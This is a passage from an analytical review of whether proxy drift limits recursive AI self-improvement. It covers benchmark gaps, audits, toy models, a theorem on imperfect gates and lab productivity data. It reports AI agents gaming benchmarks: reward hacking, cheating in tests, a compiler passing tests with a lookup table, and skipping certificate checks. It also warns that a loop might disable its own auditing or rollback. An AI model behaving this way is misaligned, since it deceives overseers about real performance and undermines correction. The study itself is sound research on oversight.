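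The noise allowance and the edit limit deal with luck. The token limit deals with a causal effect, in which a harness scores higher by using more tokens instead of working better. The screening targets tricks that suit particular tasks, but Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote and screened the proposals, so it may have missed tricks it did not recognise as such. Token count is also only a proxy for complexity, since a short list of answers uses very few tokens. Xia and colleagues used the selection tasks to choose how much extra token use to allow, and they caution that the method's success may depend on such settings.

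*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes a related technique called SkillEvoReg, adapted from a method of training neural networks. It hides random parts of an agent's written instructions, lets the agent attempt a task with the rest, and revises the instructions based on the result. The aim is presumably to stop the agent from depending on one exact combination of instructions.

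### Asking the agent to check itself

Of the remedies, the self-review that Zhao and colleagues tested takes the least extra work. If the model concludes that it is exploiting the benchmark, the loop adds a warning to later prompts but leaves the scores, tests and acceptance rule unchanged. Reviewing 15% of the steps in a 100-step run adds about 15 reviews.

The table shows the share of optimisations in which the visible score rose and the real one did not.

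| When the model reviewed its work | GPU kernels | Algorithm problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Each kernel figure comes from nearly 400 trials, so sampling noise would be unlikely to produce a 17-point fall if the trials were independent, but trials on the same kernel tend to succeed or fail together. The algorithm figures come from only ten problems. GPT-5.1-Codex benefited most, while the other two models improved less and varied more.

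Self-review targets exploits that the agent would recognise if it looked. It can't reveal overfitting or a speed-up too small to matter, which the study also counts as hacking. The loop still selects on the visible score after the review.

### Human audits

People can catch failures of any type, including ones nobody thought to test for. A geologist rejected impossible rock formations on sight, and reading one code change was enough to expose the Darwin Gödel Machine's variant 114. But reviewers can also miss whole categories of failure, as they did with Claude's supervised C compiler, which accepted invalid programs. Zhao and colleagues measured a 14.5-point gap between its visible and hidden test scores, compared with a median gap of 55 points for unsupervised agents on the same task.

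That figure makes the supervised compiler look better than it was. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the public suite that its developers had used and that it passed in full. It failed about 50 hidden tests, so if it passed those 150, it passed only about two thirds of the rest.

Zhao and colleagues start from the claim that agents now write more code than developers can review, so oversight depends on automated tests. They do not measure reviewing time. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the shortest reference program in SpecBench would take 5 hours, the longest about 370, and the supervised compiler, at 186,000 lines, about 620. SpecBench's searches typically finished in two to four hours. Reading time also understates the work, because reviewers have to check how features interact, and the number of pairs of features rises from 45 with ten features to 4,950 with a hundred.

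Human judgements are noisy too. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. If reviewers accept about half of the changes made by each of two agents, showing that a difference of 5 percentage points is twice its standard error would take about 800 reviews per agent. At half an hour per review, comparing the two agents would take about 800 hours in total. Checking the tests is also laborious. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, which makes more than 800 reviews for just over a quarter of the benchmark.

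*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* says that an automated loop shifts part of the bottleneck from expert engineering to computing. This may be true of finding improvements, but a company that wanted to understand an evolved agent before using it would still need experts. The researchers concede that their evolved agents are hard to interpret and that they don't know which parts drive performance and which are leftovers. Remedies that accept fewer changes leave the experts less to examine. REUSE left about three changes per run, while the rule that accepted any lead left 13.

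### Which costs rise as the system improves?

The cost of confirming a single step probably rises fastest. As easy improvements run out, gains shrink, and the number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the gain. Accepting a step also uses up some of the allowed risk. Better agents need longer test tasks, which cost more to run and take longer to review. On SpecBench, the gap between visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger models but larger for longer programs, so longer tasks may cancel the benefit of a stronger model.

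Smaller edits could offset some of this. If a late change affects results on only 2% of tasks instead of 10%, confirming a 1-point gain takes about 4,000 tasks, not 20,000. RRSI's limit on late edits may therefore reduce the testing needed as well as make the evidence clearer. But an agent's results also vary when nothing has changed. When Xu and colleagues retested an unchanged model, 7.5% of the results differed. At that rate, confirming a 1-point gain would take about 15,000 tasks however small the edit. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation but add to the testing.

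Better models can reduce some of the work of keeping a score reliable by helping to find faulty tests. In OpenAI's check of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents found about four fifths as many broken tasks as the engineers did.

Confirming the total gain also takes fewer tasks as the gain accumulates. Sun and colleagues show that comparing the current version directly with the first one can give a much tighter guarantee than adding up the steps, because it allows for error once instead of at every step. If ten changes have each added 1 point, about 600 tasks are enough to confirm the total gain of 10 points, even if the first and last versions disagree on 30% of tasks. Confirming each step separately would take 20,000.

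A loop on a limited budget could therefore accept changes fairly loosely and occasionally compare its latest version with its first, using tasks that played no part in the search. This comparison cannot show which of the ten changes were real improvements. It would also miss harm on tasks it doesn't include, such as the insecure code that Roesner and Kohno's agent began to write after learning to skip certificate checks.

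## Does proxy drift put a ceiling on self-improvement or only slow it?

If operators can continue paying to keep a score reliable, proxy drift makes self-improvement slower and more expensive but does not stop it. Proxy drift puts a ceiling on self-improvement only if true performance cannot pass some level however many rounds the loop runs. Which of these happens depends on how the transfer ratio changes from round to round, as a simple model with invented numbers shows.

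### A tax, a ceiling or a decline

Suppose every round adds 5 points to the selection score, on a scale with no maximum, such as a chess rating. If the transfer ratio stays at 0.6, each round adds 3 points of true performance, and 20 rounds add 60. The loop loses two fifths of its apparent gains but can keep improving indefinitely.

Suppose the ratio starts at 0.6 and shrinks by a tenth of its current value each round. The true gains are 3 points, then 2.7, then 2.43, and they add up to 30 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) after n rounds. The total is 26.4 after 20 rounds and never reaches 30. If the ratio instead drops by 0.05 each round, it reaches zero in round 13 and is negative after that, so the total gain is back to zero by round 25.

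| Case | Rise in selection score per round | Transfer ratio | Selection score gained in 20 rounds | True gain in 20 rounds | Largest true gain ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | 5 | 0.6 throughout | 100 | 60 | No limit |
| Ceiling | 5 | 0.6, shrinking by a tenth each round | 100 | 26.4 | 30 |
| Decline | 5 | 0.6, dropping by 0.05 each round | 100 | 12.5 | 19.5, after 12 rounds |
| Diminishing returns | 5, shrinking by a tenth each round | 0.6 throughout | 43.9 | 26.4 | 30 |

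The selection scores in the first three rows are identical. In the last row, drift does not get worse and the loop finds smaller improvements, yet true performance in every round is the same as in the ceiling row. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses separate terms for these two causes, one for the share of a potential gain that survives the development process and one for the growing difficulty of finding gains.

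A falling ratio does not always produce a ceiling. If the ratio in round n is 0.6 divided by n, the true gain grows without limit, but it takes more than 12,000 rounds to pass 30 points. After 20 rounds this loop has gained only 10.8 points, so it looks much worse than the loop with a ceiling.

In a recursive loop, the measured gains may also grow because the improver gets better. If they grow by 10% each round while the ratio of true to measured gain shrinks by 10%, each true gain is 0.99 times the last, and the ceiling rises from 30 to 300. If they grow by 12% while the ratio shrinks at the same rate, each true gain is larger than the last and there is no ceiling.

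### An equation for the decay

Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, offers an equation for how the link between score and goal wears away. He treats each update as a step through the space of a model's parameters. An alignment coefficient, ρ, measures how well the loop's internal score agrees with the true one, from 1 for full agreement to −1 for the opposite. The expected true gain from one step is then roughly

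ηρs² − ½ηL × η(ρ²s² + N),

where η is the step size, s is the steepness of the true score, L limits how sharply that steepness can change, and N is the combined noise of the proposals and the scoring. The first term is progress in the right direction, and the second is what the step can lose through noise and overshooting. When ρ is small, the formula guarantees a gain only if ρ is above about ηLN/(2s²).

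For the decay itself, Chojecki writes

rate of change of ρ ≈ −γ × speed of the updates,

with γ a positive constant. He calls this a heuristic, and he does not derive it or estimate γ from data. Taken literally, it is more pessimistic than a ceiling. The coefficient loses the same amount for every unit of distance the parameters move, which corresponds to the decline row of the table. If ρ starts at 0.6, loses 0.05 a round and has a threshold of 0.1, the loop has ten rounds before the guarantee lapses. Smaller steps lower the threshold, but they don't change how much alignment the loop loses per unit of distance.

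Averaging several judges also lowers the threshold, because M independent judges reduce the scoring noise by a factor of M. But real judges share errors, as Zhou's panel of three models did, and averaging does not remove them. Chojecki's threshold also assumes that systematic bias is negligible, which is optimistic for a loop that optimises against its judge.

His remedy is to refresh the judge with new human data, stronger teachers or richer checks, which brings ρ back towards 1. In the invented model, resetting the ratio to 0.6 every five rounds gives a true gain of 49 points after 20 rounds and removes the ceiling. But if each refresh restores only nine tenths of the previous starting ratio, the ceiling returns at about 123 points. So the dispute is largely about whether people can keep refreshing the judge as well as they did the last time.

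### The case for a ceiling, and the replies

One argument for a ceiling is that tests saturate, and a loop that selects on a saturated test can only choose at random among tied versions. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that evaluations meant to be hard for years now saturate within months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

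People replace saturated tests, as researchers have done with coding benchmarks, and saturation is easier to notice than drift because the selection score stops rising. But replacing tests gets harder as systems improve. METR indicated to Anthropic's readers that Claude Mythos Preview was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, which would have to take a skilled person longer than 16 hours.

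The evidence is mixed on the pessimist's claim that stronger systems are better at exploiting flaws in a test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests, but on SpecBench the stronger models had smaller gaps, and reward hacking fell during the main run of AIDE². *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a commentator's essay, claims that a loop will exploit a flaw in its metric "every time", but it also describes a loop that made about 700 attempts overnight and kept 20 of them. Those 20 cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, and they also worked on a model twice as deep.

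Better systems can also help repair tests, as OpenAI's agents did with SWE-bench Pro. The answer depends on whether systems improve faster at exploiting tests or at checking them. These results don't measure that, because they come from different models on different tasks.

Errors may also accumulate, since every later version inherits them. Pu and colleagues cite one study in which accumulated skills made it harder for an agent to retrieve what it needed, and another in which acceptance scores rose while correctness on outside checks fell. But later versions inherit real improvements too, and operators who keep an archive can restore a version from before the damage. Pu and colleagues warn, however, that if the loop can edit its own auditing or rollback procedures, a later revision may disable them.

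Proxy drift is barely a problem in some domains. Chojecki's main example is AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself. The rules decide who has won, so scoring adds no noise, and winning is the goal itself, so there is no proxy to drift. He places running code and checking formal proofs close to this ideal. Proof checking probably belongs there, provided somebody has stated the right theorem. Running code belongs there only if the tests cover the task, and the tests that SpecBench's lookup-table compiler passed did not. The reply has little force for loops that write papers or design web pages.

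### Why no automatic gate can be perfect

A theorem by Moser and colleagues seems to support the ceiling view. They treat each agent as a computer program and each update as replacing program p with program q. A program's true score is 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. A gate is a program that reads p and q, always finishes, and outputs "accept" or "reject". They prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else.

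The proof assumes that a perfect gate exists and then builds a program to defeat it:

1. Let p be a program that prints 0, so its true score is 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the pair (p, q). A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, allows a program to use a copy of its own code, so this definition is not circular.
3. If the gate accepts q, then q prints 0. If the gate rejects q, then q prints 1.

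If the gate accepts q, q scores 0 and the gate has accepted something no better than p. If it rejects q, q scores 1 and the gate has rejected a real improvement. The gate always gives an answer, so it must make one of these mistakes and cannot be perfect.

The gate can still fail even if it only has to pick one real improvement from any list that contains one, and can read the code that generates the list. The list can start with a program that prints 0 if the gate picks it and 1 otherwise, followed by endless copies of p. If the gate picks the first program, that program is not an improvement, and if it picks a copy of p or nothing, it misses the only improvement.

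In the theorem, the gate is meant to judge the true score directly, not a proxy, and it fails because a candidate's behaviour can depend on the verdict. This problem is different from proxy drift, and a better benchmark would not remove it.

### Why the theorem does not limit actual progress

The proof shows that every gate misjudges at least one candidate, but a gate could still be right about every candidate that a real loop produces. Few prompt rewrites contain a copy of the gate and do the opposite of what the gate predicts, although an agent that can read its loop's code might write something that works similarly. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates.

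The proof fails when the gate has a time limit. If the gate runs each candidate for at most a million steps, the troublesome program q cannot finish in time, because it has to run the gate, which spends up to a million steps running q. So q scores 0 and the gate correctly rejects it. Practical loops nearly always have time limits, but their guarantee then covers only the timed score and does not rule out the slow losses that Moser and colleagues constructed in their benchmark example.

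A system can also miss some improvements without running out of them. Even a gate that demands proofs, like the Gödel machine's, may accept an endless series of real improvements if the true score has no maximum. Self-improvement would then be slow, perhaps very slow, but it would have no ceiling.

The theorem covers only automatic procedures, so it does not apply to a gate that relies on human judgement. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base some decisions on something outside the loop. If a computer could in principle reproduce human judgement, the theorem would apply to human reviewers too, though their fallibility has not stopped scientific progress.

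### Telling drift apart in reported runs

To test the two views on real loops, we have to separate drift from other reasons progress stops. The curves look different if someone audits the loop as it runs.

| Why progress seems to stop | Selection score | Audit score | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy drift | Keeps rising | Flattens or falls | A new, sound selection test gets the audit score rising again |
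| Diminishing returns | Flattens | Flattens | New tests of the same kind don't help |
| Saturated selection test | Flattens near its maximum | Flattens | A harder selection test restarts both |
| Saturated audit | Keeps rising | Flattens near its maximum | A harder audit still shows gains |

Few published runs contain enough audits to fill in this table. About a quarter to a third of the Mendel Gödel Machine's gain carried over to other benchmarks, but a single audit at the end gives only an average ratio. That average could come from a constant ratio of 0.24 or from one that began at 0.6 and collapsed. ECG-RSI ran for three rounds, too few to distinguish a ceiling from diminishing returns.

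The most direct evidence that the ratio can fall comes from Gao and colleagues' reward models. Each fixed reward model had a limit, which fresh judgements should raise. The widening gap between visible and real gains in the GPU-kernel loops also looks like drift.

Progress in image classification on ImageNet, by contrast, has a longer record than any automated loop and shows almost no slowdown from proxy drift, let alone a ceiling. However, it is weak evidence about a loop that can write any program.

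AIDE² falls somewhere between. Its accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. If the loop improved only by luck, we would expect about half of them within the first 11 steps. Improvements had not obviously stopped by the end, although the later ones did not raise every outside score.

### What economists of AI calculate

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, without more researchers or computing power. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and these systems then find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of all the loops, including the direct effect of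 existing knowledge on new discoveries, add up to more than 1.

A total below 1 does not put a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency. If the total is 0.5 and the other inputs stay constant, efficiency grows roughly with the square of time, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling but its level has no limit. A finding that self-improvement will not take off is therefore little evidence about whether it will stop.

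The paper models something like proxy drift by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. It describes the worry that systems will get better at optimising AI research benchmarks without getting better at other valuable work. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into the loop. To work out whether broad capabilities accelerate too, we have to add a third term to the total, for how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as the algorithms improve. This works much like a transfer ratio that changes over time.

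Suppose the narrow loop has a total strength of 1.2, so it accelerates. If every 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3%, the total strength for broad capabilities is 0.9. The system would then find algorithmic improvements faster and faster while growth in its broad capabilities slowed.

The model also produces ceilings unrelated to a misleading score. Suppose training has two processes that use the same amount of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing to zero, overall efficiency at most doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help more with algorithms whose improvements take few resources to check, so such spurts seem likely.

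A rough estimate of the current situation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year, so the estimate sets the return to research at 1. Capabilities rise by about 6.5 index points when effective computing is multiplied by e, or about 2.7. For the loop to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

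The estimate of actual productivity comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, so a fourfold rise is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a rise of about ten to twelve times. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the return per point is increasing, so the 9% average may understate the return for the latest models.

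If the survey answers were accurate, this figure would already include the effects of proxy drift. It compares research productivity with measured points, so points that reflect only benchmark-specific gains lower the figure.

### What the laboratories measure about themselves

Anthropic says that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. That evidence also relies on proxies. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies researchers are more than twice as productive, assuming each line is as good and as concise as before. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. A twofold rise would be about 4% per index point.

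Survey evidence is no stronger. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its reasons included the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions, and earlier findings that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated.

In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, so part of the rise could come from a growing bias that the rater shares with the system it rates.

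Anthropic's system card from the same month found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go 1/(1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. This calculation treats the index as a share of working time and ignores Claude's help with the other 74%, but it shows how a large rise in the index can accompany a modest change in pace.

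According to Willison (2026), a chart published by OpenAI shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep climb after July began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is an input to research, and it would also rise if agents used more computing to achieve the same result.

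### Who expects what

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. In the invented model, the absence of flattening is weak evidence, since the selection score rises by 5 points a round whether true performance is growing, levelling off or falling. It is better evidence when the curves come from outside benchmarks that did not guide development. The Decoder also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic. This seems more likely to slow self-improvement than to cap it, but the slowdown gets worse as the amount of code grows.

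Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. These forecasts are about autonomy and speed, so someone could accept the low figures and still expect self-improvement to continue without limit.

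Chojecki comes closest to arguing that drift itself stops a loop, but only if nobody renews the judge. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. That would make the supply of good data the limit, even for a loop with a perfect proxy.

Two of the economists, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, discuss their paper in a METR (2026) research note. They list several reasons an acceleration could fizzle out, including abilities that help only with AI research and shortages of data and computing power. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.
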